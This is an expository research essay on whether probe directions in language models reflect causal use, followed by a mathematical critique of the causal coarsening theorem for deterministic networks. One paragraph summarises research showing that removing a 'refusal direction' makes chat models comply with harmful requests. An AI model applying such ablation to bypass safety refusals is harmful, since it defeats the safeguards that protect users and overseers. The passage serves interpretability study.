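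To test whether Qwen2.5-7B used this information, they paired each prompt with a version that swaps cause and effect. They took a direction from the differences between the paired activations, so it too is closer to a pattern than to a probe's weights. Removing it at layer 27 reduced the difference between the models' next-word probabilities on 30 pairs by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But changing only the activation's coordinate along that direction moved accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by at most 2.5 points.

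The two results are compatible because the first test detects any change in the probabilities, while the second detects only changes large enough to reverse the answer. The direction may influence the answer without determining it.

Ding and Zhang also patched the last token's whole activation at layer 27 from a matched commonsense question. Accuracy on 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly rose from 0% to 57.1%. This is weak evidence about the direction. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, and the last token's activation at layer 27 largely determines the answer, so the patch may have carried over the other question's answer.

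Changing the question's format had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked a yes-or-no question and 98.8% of the time when asked to choose between two labelled arrows, one pointing from each event to the other. The information can therefore reach the output, at least when the model has to choose between arrows.

The size of the original gap is less certain. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label was partly confounded with the question's format. They built six stricter sets of questions to separate causation from correlation, and on those sets the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's stated answers were both always correct.

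### The next word or the final answer

In these studies the probe's target came from outside the model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* instead compares two parts of the model's own output. In chain-of-thought, a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and it often names several candidate answers along the way. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may only be detecting the candidate the model is about to name.

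The study used puzzles with several possible answers and kept the runs in which Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly. In 353 of those runs, the model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning before the right one. At the token just before the wrong name, one probe predicted which candidate the model would name next with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. Another probe at the same token predicted the model's final answer with 22.1% accuracy, close to its chance level of 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap, with 86.7% accuracy for the next name and 24.0% for the final answer.

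The probe could read the final answer reliably only shortly before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before. To test the probe's sensitivity, the researchers added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, this signal raised accuracy to 31.7%, so the probe could detect a fairly weak signal of that form, though it might miss one that the model stores differently.

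The order was reversed for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. Probes outperformed always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23.0 points when predicting the next letter mentioned. The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and probe type, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

The researchers tried to test whether the probe's direction affects the model's answers to the puzzles by pushing layer-20 activations of Qwen3.5-4B in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. They had decided beforehand to trust the method only if it could change the answer at the position where the model writes it, but it changed none of 400 answers. The edit did affect the network, since it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases at other positions. Because the method failed the check, the study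 draws no causal conclusion from it.

Replacing the whole activation worked much better. The researchers copied the layer-20 activation from just before one candidate's name to just before another's. The model then wrote the first candidate's name 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the activation came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of these runs, compared with 0.3% without a patch. This experiment was exploratory, and the change in names is unsurprising because the activation just before a name has to contain the information that later layers use to write it. Still, the results suggest that activations in different causal groups for the next name can be in the same group, or nearly so, for the final answer.

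### What models infer about people

Demographic labels are a common target for probes because a model might treat people differently according to their race or gender. Sharma and Le (2026), in *Encoding Without Influence*, report a mismatch between how models represent demographic information and its causal effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) gives a clear example from a model that predicts how different groups answer surveys. The model's internal relations between groups partly matched those in real survey data, with correlations of up to 0.63 for political and socio-economic identity. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Because this changes the input itself, the small effect can't be explained by a badly chosen direction or a bypass path.

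The same study tested all 32 layers for a causal effect of each of six types of identity. The clearest effect came from a type that the model represented poorly, and no single layer had a reliable effect for the type it represented best. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that a user's race and gender shifted several models' internal estimates of the user's expertise but barely changed the reading level of the models' answers.

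In other studies, demographic information did influence behaviour. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found gender information concentrated in the middle MLP layers. Patching it changed the patients in clinical descriptions the model wrote, as well as predictions such as a patient's risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to manipulate. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model's mortgage decisions looked fair, but pushing its activations along a demographic direction changed the decisions. Sparse autoencoder features did not isolate the demographic information, possibly because it was spread over many of them.

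*Differential Dishonesty* gives one of the few direct measurements of how well the two directions align. Probes on Gemma 2 2B identified a user's race and gender from a name with 100% accuracy. The probe's direction had a cosine of 0.30 with the shift that names caused in the model's responses (1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment). Removing the probe's direction while the model wrote its answers still narrowed the gap in honesty towards men and women by 62%.

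*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which sparse-autoencoder features to remove from Gemma-2-9B. One selects features that correlate with a demographic label, as a probe would, and the other selects those with the largest estimated effect on the output. Selecting by effect worked better for reducing race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. For stereotypes about education, selecting by correlation worked better, and removing the features with large estimated effects increased the bias.

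### Directions that change behaviour as predicted

The best-known match uses a difference in means as the probe direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. In 13 models, removing the resulting direction made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The labels came from outside the model, since they described the requests, but chat models learn to refuse the requests labeled harmful.

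In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict what would happen next in stories that language models were writing. Four models each wrote 500 stories, and another model labelled the events by type, such as "social" for changes in the relations between characters. The probes predicted the type of the next event better than two methods that used only the text so far.

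They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B by adding a rescaled version of the social probe's weights to its activations at the last token of the prompt and at every token it wrote. At the two highest strengths, the share of social events rose or fell as intended, with some loss of quality. Each condition had 100 stories, and a comparison condition used a random direction. Gemma-4-31B's next events were at least as easy to predict, but the model showed no comparable response to steering in a pilot with 30 stories per condition.

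Some directions steer a model even though researchers can't decode the answer from its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tests function vectors, which researchers compute from activations on prompts with worked examples of a task. Adding such a vector to the model's activations on another prompt can make it perform the task. To decode the answers, the study applied the model's own output layer to intermediate activations. Steering worked but decoding failed in 14 of 72 combinations of task and model, while the reverse happened in only 3. More flexible probes recovered only some of the missing answers. Some of these vectors steered with over 90% accuracy, yet the output layer turned them into incoherent lists of words. They appear to specify a computation to perform instead of an answer.

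### What separates the successes from the failures?

The studies differ in what their probes or directions were meant to capture and in what the researchers changed.

| Study | Target | Intervention | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | Outside label: whether a statement is true | Remove the direction at one layer | 18.1% of answers flipped |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Outside label: grammatical structure | None | Not tested |
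| Ding and Zhang | Outside label: the correct answer | Change one coordinate at one token | Almost no change in accuracy |
| *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* | Model's own output: next candidate and final answer | Push at one token | Unknown, as the method failed its check |
| *Differential Dishonesty* | Outside label: the user's race and gender | Remove the direction during generation | Gender gap narrowed by 62% |
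| Jung and colleagues | Model's own output: type of the next event | Push at every generated token | As intended in OLMo, not in Gemma |

Whether a probe predicts outside labels or the model's own behaviour does not by itself determine whether its direction changes that behaviour. Directions for refusal and gender found with outside labels changed behaviour, while a direction that predicted Gemma's own stories had no effect on the model. An outside label is more likely to give a useful direction when the model's behaviour depends on what the label describes. Training a model to refuse harmful requests encourages it to use information about harmfulness, but when a model is told to lie about facts, its answers need not follow the truth.

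How much of the run the researchers edited may matter more. Jung and colleagues intervened throughout generation, as did *Differential Dishonesty*, whereas Ding and Zhang changed one number at one token. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that probes in Llama-3.2-3B identified a prompt's task with 100% accuracy, but patching any one of the same positions never transferred the task to another prompt, at any of the model's 28 layers. The study concludes that the model spreads information about the task over many positions, so patching one leaves most of that information in place.

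Studies also differ in how they measure behaviour. Several successes are shifts in an average, such as the share of social events, whereas some failures come from tests that count reversed decisions. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports both kinds of result in one chess-playing transformer. A probe could detect when a piece was pinned, meaning it could not move without exposing its king to capture. Pushing activations along a difference-in-means direction for pins changed the model's estimates of who would win but rarely changed its recommended move. A nearly perpendicular direction for a broader idea, a king lined up with an enemy piece, changed the estimates even more, which would not have been found by comparing the pin direction only with a random one.

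Adding a direction and removing it test different things, as the forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* points out. If adding the direction changes behaviour, it is sufficient to cause the change, but the model may not use it in ordinary runs. Adding a large multiple of the direction can also produce activations that no real input would. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it, subject to the problems with erasure described earlier.

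Jung and colleagues used the same kind of label and the same procedure for OLMo and Gemma, so these differences don't explain why only OLMo responded to steering. The pilot was small, and Gemma might have responded at another layer or steering strength.

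## When does prediction reveal the causal groups?

Finding causal groups by experiment alone takes many experiments, whereas finding observational groups requires only a record of ordinary runs. If each causal group is made up of whole observational groups, a researcher can learn the observational groups first and then run a few experiments to find out which to merge. The causal coarsening theorem, which Chalupka and colleagues first stated for images, is meant to justify this shortcut.

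The theorem concerns an image I, a behaviour T that equals 0 or 1, and a hidden variable H that may influence both. Each has a finite number of possible values. The behaviour comes after the image, so it can't influence the image. For each image i, there are two probabilities to compare:

O(i) = P(T = 0 | I = i) = Σₕ P(T = 0 | i, h) · P(h | i)

C(i) = P(T = 0 | do(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T = 0 | i, h) · P(h)

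As before, images with the same O form an observational group, and images with the same C form a causal group.

### The bars example in numbers

In the earlier example of images with vertical and horizontal bars, let H be the fair coin that decides whether the image contains a vertical bar. These are the values of P(T = 0):

| Image | If H = 0 | If H = 1 | Ordinary images (O) | Images set by an experimenter (C) |
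|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Vertical bar only | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Both bars | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

An ordinary image has a vertical bar exactly when H = 1, so O takes four different values. C averages over the two values of H, so it is (1 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.83 without a horizontal bar and (0.33 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.17 with one. The four observational groups therefore merge into two causal groups.

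### The spurious correlate

In this example, the vertical bar is what Chalupka and colleagues call a spurious correlate, a variable that distinguishes the observational groups within each causal group. Their general method for constructing one is to number the observational groups within each causal group and assign each image the number of its observational group. The causal group and this number together contain all the information in the image that helps predict T. They also prove that no variable with lower entropy than this pair contains as much.

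By the paper's own probabilities, the horizontal bar is more strongly correlated with the behaviour than the vertical bar, although the paper describes the two correlations as equally strong. In ordinary images, P(T = 0) is 0.83 without a horizontal bar and 0.17 with one, compared with about 0.67 without a vertical bar and 0.33 with one.

Even when prediction reveals the right causal groups, it may not reveal the size of their effects, because a causal group can also carry predictive information that is not causal. Suppose an image is either all white or all black, and H is a fair coin that equals 1 for 80% of white images and 20% of black ones. Let P(T = 1) be 0.2, plus 0.3 if the image is white and 0.4 if H = 1. In ordinary images, P(T = 1) is 0.82 for white and 0.28 for black. When an experimenter sets the colour, the values are 0.70 and 0.40. Both partitions have the same two groups,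 so there is no spurious correlate, but the observed difference is 0.54 while the causal difference is 0.30.

### The 2015 theorem and its error

The 2015 version of the theorem starts from a fixed observational partition. Chalupka and colleagues claimed that almost all distributions over T, H and I that produce this partition also produce a causal partition that is a coarsening of it. "Almost all" means all except a set of Lebesgue measure zero, which has no volume in the space of distributions, just as a line has no area in a square.

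In the doctoral thesis *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, Chalupka (2017) thanks Jiji Zhang for finding an error in an earlier version of the theorem. The acknowledgement does not describe the error, but a small example shows that the 2015 statement is false.

Suppose there are three equally common images, i, j and k, and H is a fair coin. H equals 1 in 50% of the cases where i appears, 80% for j and 20% for k. For image i, P(T = 0) is 0.2 when H = 0 and 0.8 when H = 1. For image j, the two values are 0.1 and 0.6. Then

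O(i) = 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.5

O(j) = 0.2 · 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.5

C(i) = 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.5

C(j) = 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.35

The two images are in the same observational group but have different effects, so the causal partition splits that group.

This is the usual result once the observational partition is fixed. Let x be P(T = 0) for image j when H = 0. To keep O(j) at 0.5, P(T = 0) when H = 1 must be 0.625 − 0.25x. C(j) then equals C(i) only if x is 0.5. For every other x between 0 and 1, the causal partition splits the observational group.

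The 2015 proof first shows that if no partition is fixed, it is rare for two images to have the same O but different effects. This is correct but not very useful, because exact ties in O are so rare that almost every distribution puts each image in its own observational group, and every partition is a coarsening of that one. The proof then applies the same reasoning to distributions with a fixed observational partition. But fixing the partition guarantees ties within each group, so the rarity of ties no longer rules out two images in the same group having different effects.

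### The corrected theorem

Chalupka's corrected version holds fixed the causal partition and a second partition, called the confounding partition. Two images i and j are in the same confounding group if they are equally likely given every hidden state h, that is, if P(i | h) = P(j | h) for all h. Among the distributions that produce these two partitions, those for which the causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational partition have measure zero.

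The thesis's statement of the theorem contains a misprint. It defines the second partition by P(T | I), which would be the observational partition again. The surrounding definitions and the proof use P(I | H), as does *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025), in equivalent notation.

With these two partitions fixed, observational groups can form for a systematic reason. In the bars example, all images with only a vertical bar are equally common for each setting of the coins, and the behaviour responds to them in the same way, so they have the same O however biased the coins are. An image with no bars has the same effect as an image with only a vertical bar, but prediction separates them because they occur with different values of H and so belong to different confounding groups.

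### Why violations are rare

The proof describes each distribution by three sets of numbers:

- α(h, i) = P(T = 0 | h, i), the behaviour's response to each image in each hidden state
- β(i, h) = P(i | h), how common each image is in each hidden state
- γ(h) = P(h), how common each hidden state is

In these terms, the two probabilities for an image are

O(i) = Σₕ α(h, i) β(i, h) γ(h) / Σₕ β(i, h) γ(h)

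C(i) = Σₕ α(h, i) γ(h)

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Fix α and β, and let γ vary. Fixing β fixes the confounding partition.
2. Fixing α also fixes the causal partition for almost every γ. If two images respond differently to some hidden state, their averages C(i) and C(j) can be equal only if γ satisfies a particular linear equation, and few values of γ do.
3. Take two images with different effects. They violate the theorem if O(i) = O(j). Multiplying out the fractions turns this into a polynomial equation in γ:

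   [Σₕ α(h, i) β(i, h) γ(h)] · [Σₕ β(j, h) γ(h)] − [Σₕ α(h, j) β(j, h) γ(h)] · [Σₕ β(i, h) γ(h)] = 0

4. Show that the equation is nontrivial, meaning that at least one γ does not satisfy it. A nontrivial polynomial equals zero only on a set of measure zero.
5. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the violations from all pairs together still have measure zero. Integrating over all permitted values of α and β completes the proof.

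The example with images i, j and k shows how this works when H has only two values. Keep its α and β, but let the coin be biased, with g = P(H = 1). Image i is equally common in both hidden states, and image j is four times as common when H = 1. This gives

O(i) = 0.2 + 0.6g

O(j) = (0.1 + 2.3g) / (1 + 3g)

Setting these equal gives 1.8g² − 1.1g + 0.1 = 0, whose only solutions are g = 1/2 and g = 1/9. The original example used a fair coin (g = 1/2), one of the two values that cause a violation. For any other g, prediction separates i from j.

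For step 4, Chalupka starts with equally common hidden states and shifts a little probability from one to another. A simpler check puts all the probability on a single hidden state h. The left side of the equation then becomes

β(i, h) β(j, h) [α(h, i) − α(h, j)]

If the two images have different effects, α must differ for at least one hidden state h, and this expression is nonzero at that h as long as both images can occur in it. Deterministic networks violate this condition, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

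The result for fixed α and β is the useful part of the proof. If a causal group contains several images, the equalities that put them in the same group already restrict the distributions to a set of measure zero, so the final integral would be zero even if violations were common within that set.

### When groups arise by coincidence

Chalupka explicitly assumes that observational groups do not come from coincidental combinations of parameters. Images should share a group because they have the same α and β, as the images with only a vertical bar do, not because different values happen to give the same total. Eberhardt's slides about this work, *Causal Macro Variables*, list this as a technical assumption about the nature of confounding.

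Replacing both 0.66 and 0.33 with 0.5 in the bars example violates the assumption. P(T = 0) is then 0.5 for ordinary images with only a vertical bar and for those with only a horizontal bar, so they form one observational group. Their effects still differ, at 0.75 and 0.25. Changing the bias of the coin would not make these probabilities differ, because a vertical bar never appears in ordinary images when H = 0.

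Chalupka and colleagues constructed counterexamples of their own with three images and a two-valued H. Their three examples have the same β and γ and differ only in α. Their parameters give the following values of P(T = 0), rounded to three decimal places:

| Relation between the partitions | O for images 0, 1 and 2 | C for images 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal partition is coarser, as in the theorem | 0.125, 0.067, 0.364 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.287 |
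| Observational partition is coarser | 0.228, 0.228, 0.364 | 0.230, 0.455, 0.287 |
| Neither is a coarsening of the other | 0.125, 0.067, 0.067 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.085 |

In the second example, images 0 and 1 predict the same behaviour, but one has almost twice the effect of the other on P(T = 0). In the third, grouping by prediction separates images 0 and 1, which have the same effect, and puts images 1 and 2 together, which have different effects. Chalupka and colleagues had to tune the parameters carefully to produce these violations.

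It is less clear whether such coincidences are rare in practice. Chalupka acknowledges that equal parameters also have measure zero in the space of all distributions, so measure theory alone gives no reason to expect equal parameters more often than a coincidental tie. That expectation has to rest on the belief that the world contains large-scale causes, such as temperature, whose effects do not depend on small-scale details. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that the measure-zero result matters only to someone who accepts Lebesgue measure as a guide to which distributions are likely.

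Real data also contain estimation error, so researchers have to treat nearly equal probabilities as equal. In the example with the biased coin, O(i) and O(j) are exactly equal for only two values of g, but they are within 0.01 of each other for about 11% of the possible values. The effects of the two images differ by at least 0.1 throughout. A researcher who can't detect differences of 0.01 could therefore often put i and j in the same group, and the theorem does not rule this out.

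### One experiment per observational group

If the assumptions hold, one experiment per observational group is enough to find the causal partition. Chalupka and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Estimate P(T | I) from ordinary data and sort the images into observational groups.
2. Choose one image from each group and measure its effect by experiment.
3. Give every other image in the group the same effect.
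4. Train a network on these labels so that it can predict the effects of new images.

The bars example would need four experiments, no matter how many different images there were. An experiment here means estimating one image's effect, which may take many trials. For instance, a researcher would have to show an image repeatedly to find out whether it makes a neuron fire.

If a group contains images with different effects, step 3 assigns the wrong effect to some of them. In the altered bars example, an experimenter might choose an image with a vertical bar, measure an effect of 0.75 and assign it to images with only a horizontal bar, whose effect is 0.25. The ordinary data would not reveal the mistake, but experimenters using probes and patches could detect it by testing more than one image from each group.

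Chalupka and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated images of bars. They used the labels to train a small network, which then guided edits meant to add or remove the cause of the behaviour. At first, about 40% of the edits failed. They measured the effects of edited images, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. After twenty rounds, 6 of 100 edits failed. Correct labels for ordinary images were therefore not enough to teach the network which edits would change the behaviour, probably because edited images can look quite different from the training images.

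### When the effect is not chosen in advance

The original theorem applies to a behaviour that someone has already defined, such as whether a neuron fires. In 2016, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt extended it to cases where the effect, like the cause, consists of many detailed measurements, such as the activity of many neurons. Two causes are in the same group if each outcome is as probable under one as under the other. Two outcomes are in the same group if every cause makes them equally probable. Each grouping has an observational and a causal version, and the extended theorem relates the two.

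Chalupka illustrates this with an invented study of colour and skin conductance. Latitude is the hidden variable, since people in warmer climates have higher skin conductance and see more warm colours. The observational partition divides hues into four equal ranges and skin conductance into above and below average. The probability of above-average conductance is 1, 1/3, 0 and 4/5 for the four ranges in order. Redness is the only property of hue that affects conductance, so the causal partition merges the first and last ranges, which contain the red hues, and merges the middle two. Whether the hue is warm is a spurious correlate of conductance.

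Chalupka also applied the method to records of wind and sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific. The method found four groups of wind patterns and four of temperature patterns, including El Niño and La Niña, without labels for these events. Nobody can set the winds over the Pacific to test which groups to merge, so the groups are observational, and their causal interpretation depends on what climate scientists already know.

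### Continuous outcomes

Huang and colleagues extended the theorem to continuous outcomes, such as income, by sorting them into bins. Two causes are in the same observational group if each bin has the same probability whichever of the two is observed. The causal partition applies the same rule to the probabilities that result from setting the cause. Their informal summary reverses the direction of the theorem, but their formal statement has it right.

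The extension allows a continuous outcome by dividing it into bins, but the proof still treats the hidden variable and the cause as discrete. It sums over separate values of the hidden variable and gives each value of the cause its own probability. The groups also depend on the choice of bins, because two causes that produce different incomes end up in the same group if those incomes fall within the same bins.

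Huang and colleagues tested binning on data from the National Supported Work programme, a randomised trial of job training. With the original income figures, their algorithm found a group containing only people who had not received training. They then tried 13 numbers of bins, from 10 to 435, and recovered such a group with only two, 218 and 435. They suggest that using more bins makes finding such a group more likely, but 392 bins did not produce one. The algorithm also involves randomness, so these results are weak evidence about how many bins to use.

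### Does the right grouping depend on its use?

Kinney and Watson accept the mathematics but argue that the resulting groups can be the wrong ones for the person using them. They give invented probabilities for a person's age at death under three smoking habits:

| Habit | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
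| Does not smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The causal partition separates the two kinds of smoker, although no probability differs by more than 0.004 between them. For most purposes, we would want to merge them. Among the outcomes, dying before 50 and living to 90 are equally probable in every row, so the extended theory groups them together, even though hardly anyone would consider them equivalent.

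Kinney and Watson's alternative starts from a person's utilities, which measure how much they value each combination of cause and outcome. Outcomes are in the same group if the person values them equally whatever the cause. Causes are in the same group if they all give the highest expected utility or if none of them does. Kinney and Watson prove a measure-zero result for this version too. In their example, not smoking has the highest expected utility, at about 1,947, compared with 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking another brand, so the two kinds of smoking form one group.

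This gives the intended answer, but the two kinds of smoking share a group only because neither is the best option. A habit with an expected utility of zero would be in the same group. The grouping is therefore of little use for choosing among the other options when the best one is unavailable.

Their two criticisms also differ in scope. The strange grouping of early and late deaths arises only when the outcome groups are derived from the theory, so a researcher who chooses an outcome in advance, such as death before 70, avoids it. Even then, the two kinds of smoker remain in separate causal groups, because their probabilities are 0.276 and 0.274 and the definition requires exact equality. To merge them, the researcher has to judge which differences are too small to matter, and the theorem gives no criterion for that.

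## Why does the theorem's guarantee fail for deterministic networks?

In a network, the theorem's hidden variable H is the input, the image I is the activation A at the site, and the behaviour T is the output Y. A given prompt always produces the same activation. Once the prompt and the patched activation are both fixed, the rest of the network always gives the same top answer. Two of the three sets of numbers in the theorem's proof therefore contain only zeros and ones:

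| In the proof | In a network | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| β(i, h) = P(I = i \| H = h) | Whether prompt h produces activation i | 0 or 1 |
| α(h, i) = P(T = 0 \| H = h, I = i) | Whether the top answer is 0 when activation i is patched into prompt h | 0 or 1 |
| γ(h) = P(H = h) | How common prompt h is | Anything from 0 to 1 |

With two hidden states and two activations, seven numbers between 0 and 1 describe a distribution: four for α, two for β and one for γ. Their possible values form a seven-dimensional cube, and the theorem allows exceptions on any part of it that has no volume. Determinism fixes six of the numbers at 0 or 1, so a deterministic network lies on an edge of the cube. An edge has no volume, so the theorem can hold even if every deterministic network is an exception.

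### An output that depends on a mismatch

Take the network with the unread copy again, where R equals 1 for 30% of inputs and A = R in every ordinary run, but change what it outputs. The output is now 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match:

Y = A XOR R

A network might compute this to check two stored copies against each other. In ordinary runs they always match:

P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = P(R = 1 | A = 0) = 0

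P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = P(R = 0 | A = 1) = 0

Both activations therefore belong to one observational group. When a researcher sets A by patching, R keeps the value that the input gave it:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(R = 1) = 0.3

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(R = 0) = 0.7

There are two causal groups, so the causal partition splits an observational group, which should almost never happen according to the theorem. The unread copy had the opposite mismatch, since it predicted the output perfectly but had no effect on it.

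The proof compares two activations with different effects. It needs at least one γ for which this polynomial is not zero:

[Σₕ α(h, 0) β(0, h) γ(h)] · [Σₕ β(1, h) γ(h)] − [Σₕ α(h, 1) β(1, h) γ(h)] · [Σₕ β(0, h) γ(h)]

Let the hidden state h be the value of R. Both α(h, i) and β(i, h) then equal 1 when h = i and 0 otherwise, so the four sums are

Σₕ α(h, 0) β(0, h) γ(h) = γ(0)

Σₕ β(1, h) γ(h) = γ(1)

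Σₕ α(h, 1) β(1, h) γ(h) = γ(1)

Σₕ β(0, h) γ(h) = γ(0)

and the polynomial is

γ(0) γ(1) − γ(1) γ(0) = 0

for every γ. Chalupka's step of shifting probability from one hidden state to another is meant to unbalance the polynomial's positive and negative terms. In this network the two terms are the same product, so they cancel however the probability moves. Huang and colleagues rely on the same step in their extension to continuous outcomes, where they describe the polynomial constraints as non-trivial.

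The theorem survives because the values of α and β that make the polynomial vanish everywhere themselves have measure zero, and the proof's final integral ignores them. A little noise shows how narrowly it survives. Suppose the network miscopies R to the site in 1% of runs, at random. Then

P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.003 / 0.696 ≈ 0.004

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 0.007 / 0.304 ≈ 0.023

The two activations now differ in what they predict, as the theorem requires. But the observed difference in prediction is about 0.02, while the difference in effect is still 0.4. Less noise would shrink the difference in prediction further.

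If R equals 1 for exactly half of the inputs, both activations have an average effect of 0.5 and form one causal group. Coarsening then holds, but only because each activation mismatches the context in half of the runs, which makes the averages equal. Replacing a 0 at the site with a 1, or a 1 with a 0, still changes the output from 0 to 1.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) describes a more familiar XOR example, in which the XOR of two independent fair coins, with some noise, determines a third variable. Neither coin alone predicts the result, but if one coin were biased, the other would predict it. In the network above, the failure remains however R is biased, because A and R never differ in an ordinary run.

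### Only ordinary runs enter the comparison

The same thing can happen in any deterministic network. Let S(i) be the set of prompts that produce activation i. No prompt produces two activations at one site, so S(i) and S(j) never overlap, and the polynomial for activations i and j becomes

[Σ α(h, i) γ(h)] · [Σ γ(k)] − [Σ α(k, j) γ(k)] · [Σ γ(h)]

= Σ γ(h) γ(k) [α(h, i) − α(k, j)]

where h runs over the prompts in S(i) and k over those in S(j).

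Every α in this expression comes from an ordinary run, because prompt h produces i without patching and prompt k produces j without patching. The expression has no term for the effect of patching i into another prompt. If all the prompts in both sets get the same answer, the polynomial is zero for every γ, even if i and j have different effects when patched into other prompts.

### Four prompts and sixteen pairings

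In this example with four equally common prompts, each partition splits groups in the other. Each prompt has its own activation and context. The rows below are patched activations, the columns are contexts, and each cell gives the network's answer. Bold cells are the ordinary runs.

| Activation | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
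| a₂ | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a₃ | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0.75 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0.25 |

The ordinary answers are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the observational groups are {a₁, a₂} and {a₃, a₄}. The averages give the causal groups {a₁}, {a₂, a₄} and {a₃}. Neither partition is a coarsening of the other, because the causal partition splits both observational groups and the observational partition separates a₂ from a₄.

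The first two prompts get the same answer for different reasons. Activation a₁ produces a 1 in every context, but a₂ does so only in context 2, where every activation produces a 1. Activations a₂ and a₄ match in all four contexts, so their tie does not come from averaging.

Changing how common the prompts are does not help. The average effects are

C(a₁) = 1

C(a₂) = C(a₄) = γ(2)

C(a₃) = 1 − γ(3)

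As long as all four prompts occur, C(a₁) is greater than C(a₂) and C(a₃) is greater than C(a₄). A researcher who ran one experiment per observational group might test a₁ and a₃, then assign an effect of 1 to a₂ and 0.75 to a₄, when the true effect of each is 0.25.

This table is typical for its size. If we keep the four ordinary answers, there are 4,096 ways to fill the other twelve cells. Activations a₁ and a₂ tie when their rows contain the same number of ones outside the ordinary runs, which happens in 20 of 64 cases, and the same is true for a₃ and a₄. The causal partition is therefore a coarsening in 20 · 20 = 400 tables, or about 10%. If no two sets of prompts have the same total probability, the rows must match cell by cell, and the causal partition is a coarsening in only 16 tables.

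Coarsening does hold at some sites in real networks, which aren't random tables. For instance, if no later computation uses the site, there is only one causal group, so no observational group can split. But a network that gives one of two answers has at most two observational groups, while its activations may have as many different average effects as there are prompts.

### Does each prompt have its own activation?

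The last token of a prompt normally does have an activation that no other prompt shares. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for transformers in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. They assume that the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, any two different prompts then have different final vectors at their last tokens. The argument has three steps:

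1. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.
2. The distance is not zero everywhere. If the prompts first differ at an early token, for example, some setting of the weights makes an attention head copy that token to the last position.
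3. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into one without. The trained weights therefore still have a density and avoid the measure-zero set.

The same reasoning applies to the last token's activation after an earlier layer, because a transformer cut off at that layer is itself a transformer. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation. Two prompts can still have the same activation if, for instance, two tokens have identical embeddings or coarse rounding removes the difference between the values.

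If the site is the last token's activation and the output is the top answer, S(i) contains one prompt for each i, so all prompts with the same answer form one observational group. Coarsening would require all of their activations to have the same average effect when patched into other prompts, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. For example, two prompts might both continue with "Paris", one because the last token's activation already encodes the city and the other because later layers copy it from an earlier token. Patching the first activation into a prompt about Rome could change the answer to "Paris", while patching the second might not change it.

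An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result to the full probability distribution over next tokens. With probability one, no two prompts produce exactly the same distribution. The paper needs this result to show that text generated under a hidden prompt can, in principle, identify that prompt. Only the second step of the argument needs much change. It now uses output weights that give the two prompts different highest-scoring tokens.

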